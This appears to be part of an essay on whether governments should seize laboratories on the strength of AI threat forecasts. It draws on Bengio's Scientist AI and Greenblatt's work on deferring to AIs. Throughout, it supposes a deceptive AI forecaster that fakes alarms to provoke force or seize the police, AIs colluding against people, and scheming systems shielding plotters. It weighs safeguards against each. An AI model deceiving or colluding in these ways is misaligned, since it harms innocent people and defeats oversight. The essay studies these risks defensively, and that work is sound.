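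But a deceptive system would raise alarms more often if it knew that every alarm led to a seizure. If it named three laboratories in each of the 500 periods with a deceptive system, the 1,500 false alarms would cause losses of 57,600 units, and the rule would do more harm than good. If officials searched first, those false alarms would cause losses of at most 1,500 units, while the honest alarms would save about 39,900.

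Officials would eventually notice that most alarms were false, although a system could avoid this by lying rarely and choosing its targets well. Unintentional errors also add up. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 errors a year.

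In their work on a disinterested AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues set one limit on the extra risk from releasing a single answer and another on the extra risk from the whole series, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to something dangerous. A government could similarly allow, say, three forecast-based seizures a year and require a vote of parliament for a fourth. A system trying to take over the police would exceed this limit, though a genuine wave of plots might too.

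A standing rule can also remove an AI's reason to lie. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* discusses a version in which the mugger threatens to torture people unless Pascal pays. If Pascal commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail, a mugger gains nothing by threatening him. Likewise, if a government never used force on an AI's word, a deceptive system would have no reason to invent plots to provoke it into using force. But real plotters would not give up because the government ignored warnings about them, so the comparison supports ignoring false alarms much better than ignoring true ones.

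The refusal rule's success could also tempt officials to break it. If the rule stopped deceptive systems from raising more alarms than honest ones, each alarm would become more believable, and the 30% forecast would imply a probability of about 28.5%. Officials could then gain about 416 units by breaking the rule, compared with 399 by searching first. If they often broke it, deceptive systems would have a reason to lie again. The rule therefore works best if the officials who receive the alarms cannot waive it.

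### Less strict rules

The least harmful change would be to allow a compulsory search but not a seizure. A forced search is still coercive, so it breaks the refusal rule, and the staff could reasonably object to having police in their offices because of an unexplained number. But a false alarm would do far less damage than it would with a seizure, and the search could produce evidence that a judge and the staff could examine. A government should prefer a search to immediate seizure unless it has unusually good reason to trust the system or expects the search to fail.

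Officials could pause the laboratory's work during the search, with full pay for the staff. If this costs another 4 units, the pause would be worthwhile at 8.3% as long as it stopped at least 3 or 4 in every 100 real plotters from acting once the search had alerted them. It should expire after a few days unless the search finds something, because a pause that officials can renew based on the same forecast would gradually become a seizure. Compensation makes a mistaken pause easier to bear, but it cannot restore lost experiments or a reputation ruined by the news.

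Pascal's mistake suggests another rule: before any forecast arrives, Parliament could decide how much harm to assume for each kind of threat. It could set the figure for an engineered release at 2,000 units and the threshold for a seizure at 2.5%. If the system then described something a thousand times worse, the threshold would stay the same. Parliament could change the figure later, but only for future forecasts. The first warning of a new kind of disaster might therefore receive too little weight. That seems acceptable if officials can still search, but much less so if they have only a few hours.

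A fixed threshold does not stop a system from reporting 30% when its actual estimate is 0.1%. Separating the forecaster from whoever proposes the action would help. Officials could ask the system about every licensed laboratory on a list drawn up by another agency, without telling it which ones they suspected or what action they might take. A separate team would propose searches, and a judge would approve them. The system could still report a high probability for one laboratory, but it could no longer control the timing, the remedy or the accompanying explanation.

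Officials would also have to word their question so that the answer doesn't depend on how they respond to it. Suppose they seize any laboratory whose forecast risk is above 10%, and a seizure reduces the risk from 30% to 6%. If the system forecasts 30%, they will seize the laboratory and the risk will be 6%. If it forecasts 6%, they won't act and the risk will be 30%. Both forecasts would be wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests avoiding such problems by asking for the probability on the assumption that the AI's answer has no influence on the world. The system can then answer 30% without contradicting itself. The same assumption is meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, where several answers could each come true because people believed them.

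A stricter safeguard would require a second system, built by another organization from different data, to confirm the forecast. Suppose it confirms 80% of honest alarms. If it also confirms 2% of deceptive ones, its agreement would raise the officials' estimate from 8.3% to about 28%, high enough to justify an immediate seizure. If it confirms 40% of deceptive ones, the estimate would rise only to about 13%, and officials should still search first. Today's models share many errors, so consulting two leading chatbots may be closer to the second case.

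Collusion would be worse than shared errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that AI agents could cooperate against people without being programmed to, if this helped them achieve their goals. It says this is a particular concern with copies of one AI, or an AI and its improved successors, because they are likely to share goals. A government that relied on confirmation should therefore use systems from separate developers and prevent them from communicating.

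### Blocking an AI instead of a person

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a use for AI threat forecasts that avoids many of these problems. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Because people disagree about what counts as harm, it would consider several plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the chance that the action would break the rule under at least one of them.

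*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supplies some of the mathematics. It looks for cautious limits on the probability of harm when the data leave uncertain which theory of the world is true. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk, while another has a 10% chance and implies a 30% risk. The average risk is about 3.1%, but a cautious system might use the 30% figure instead. With a 5% limit, it would block an action that a system using the average would allow.

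Blocking an AI is usually a much smaller intrusion than detaining a person. If one of the laboratory's staff asked an AI to help make a pathogen more contagious, a wrong refusal might delay a legitimate experiment by a day. Suppose that delay does 0.1 units of harm and a correct refusal prevents half of the releases that would depend on the answer. Refusing would be justified at any risk above 0.01%, so even the analysts' estimate of 0.1% would be enough. Nobody would need to know why the Scientist AI forecast a risk, and the laboratory could appeal while its staff remained free.

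The same caution would be dangerous if used to justify seizures, because a system that always acted on the most alarming plausible theory would send the police to many more harmless laboratories. Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat withholding an answer as the safe default in their method, and they say that cases where doing nothing carries its own risk need separate analysis. The laboratory case is one of these, since officials who do nothing may allow a release.

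A government could instead let forecasts prevent force but never authorize it. If analysts wanted to raid a laboratory and the system forecast that the raid would do more harm than good, officials would have to wait. This would protect people from some human mistakes. But a deceptive system could use this power to protect a real plotter, perhaps one who was helping it. Its objections should therefore lead to a review, not automatically cancel the raid.

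### Will governments be able to refuse?

The strongest practical challenge to the refusal rule is that governments may not be able to follow it. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AIs become more capable, avoiding deference to them will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" for more and more decisions. In the fullest version of deference, AIs would do almost all the work of making their successors safe, making strategic decisions, and managing outside threats, including bioweapons.

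The pressure he describes is easy to imagine in the laboratory case. If AI systems produced thousands of credible warnings a day, human analysts could not investigate them all, and officials might have AIs investigate them too. A government might fear falling behind a rival that acted on such warnings immediately. Public support for refusal would probably end after one large attack that the government's own system had predicted.

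People already depend on others for most of what they believe. *The problem of graceful deference* points out that someone can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions they care about, though it also warns that deference has serious dangers. Refusing ever to believe an AI would give up useful evidence for little benefit, and the refusal rule does not require it. Officials may believe the 30% forecast and start looking for evidence at once. The rule limits only what they may do to people before they find any.

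Greenblatt's caveats also weaken the case for letting AIs authorize force. He says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better. He allows for partial deference, in which people trust AIs with some tasks and keep control of others, and he wants humans to keep control of long-run decisions about values. Officials could therefore defer to AIs on the probability of a disaster and still decide for themselves how many innocent people they may detain to prevent it.

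More importantly, Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have separately solved the problem of AIs that secretly scheme against them. In the laboratory case, doubts about this reduce the forecast from 30% to 8.3%. If developers could show that the system was honest, much of the argument for refusal would disappear. Greenblatt thinks that people with too little time might reasonably defer, as a last resort, even to AIs that were probably scheming. That could make sense if every alternative were worse, but officials who can inspect a laboratory this afternoon have a better one.

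Replies to the LessWrong copy of *How do we more safely defer to AIs* raise two further doubts. Greenblatt guesses that AIs with judgment as good as that of top human experts would be good enough, perhaps if they combined several ways of reasoning. One commenter objects that human experts disagree strongly about AI risk and don't combine their views in this way, so AIs that resembled them might share the same bias. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for such biases, but he called the point about companies preferring their own ways of reasoning fair. Another commenter hopes that people can do much of the high-level planning in advance and then defer to AIs mostly on how to carry it out. For threat forecasts, people would decide beforehand which evidence justifies which kind of force, and AIs would help find that evidence.

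The infeasibility argument is therefore much stronger against refusing to believe AIs than against limiting what governments do with AI forecasts. It is also stronger when a threat leaves less time to respond. A country under missile attack may have only minutes, so requiring a human search would in effect prevent a response. The laboratory forecast covers 60 days. A government that spent the first days searching would lose some of its chance to prevent a release, but it would hardly become uncompetitive.
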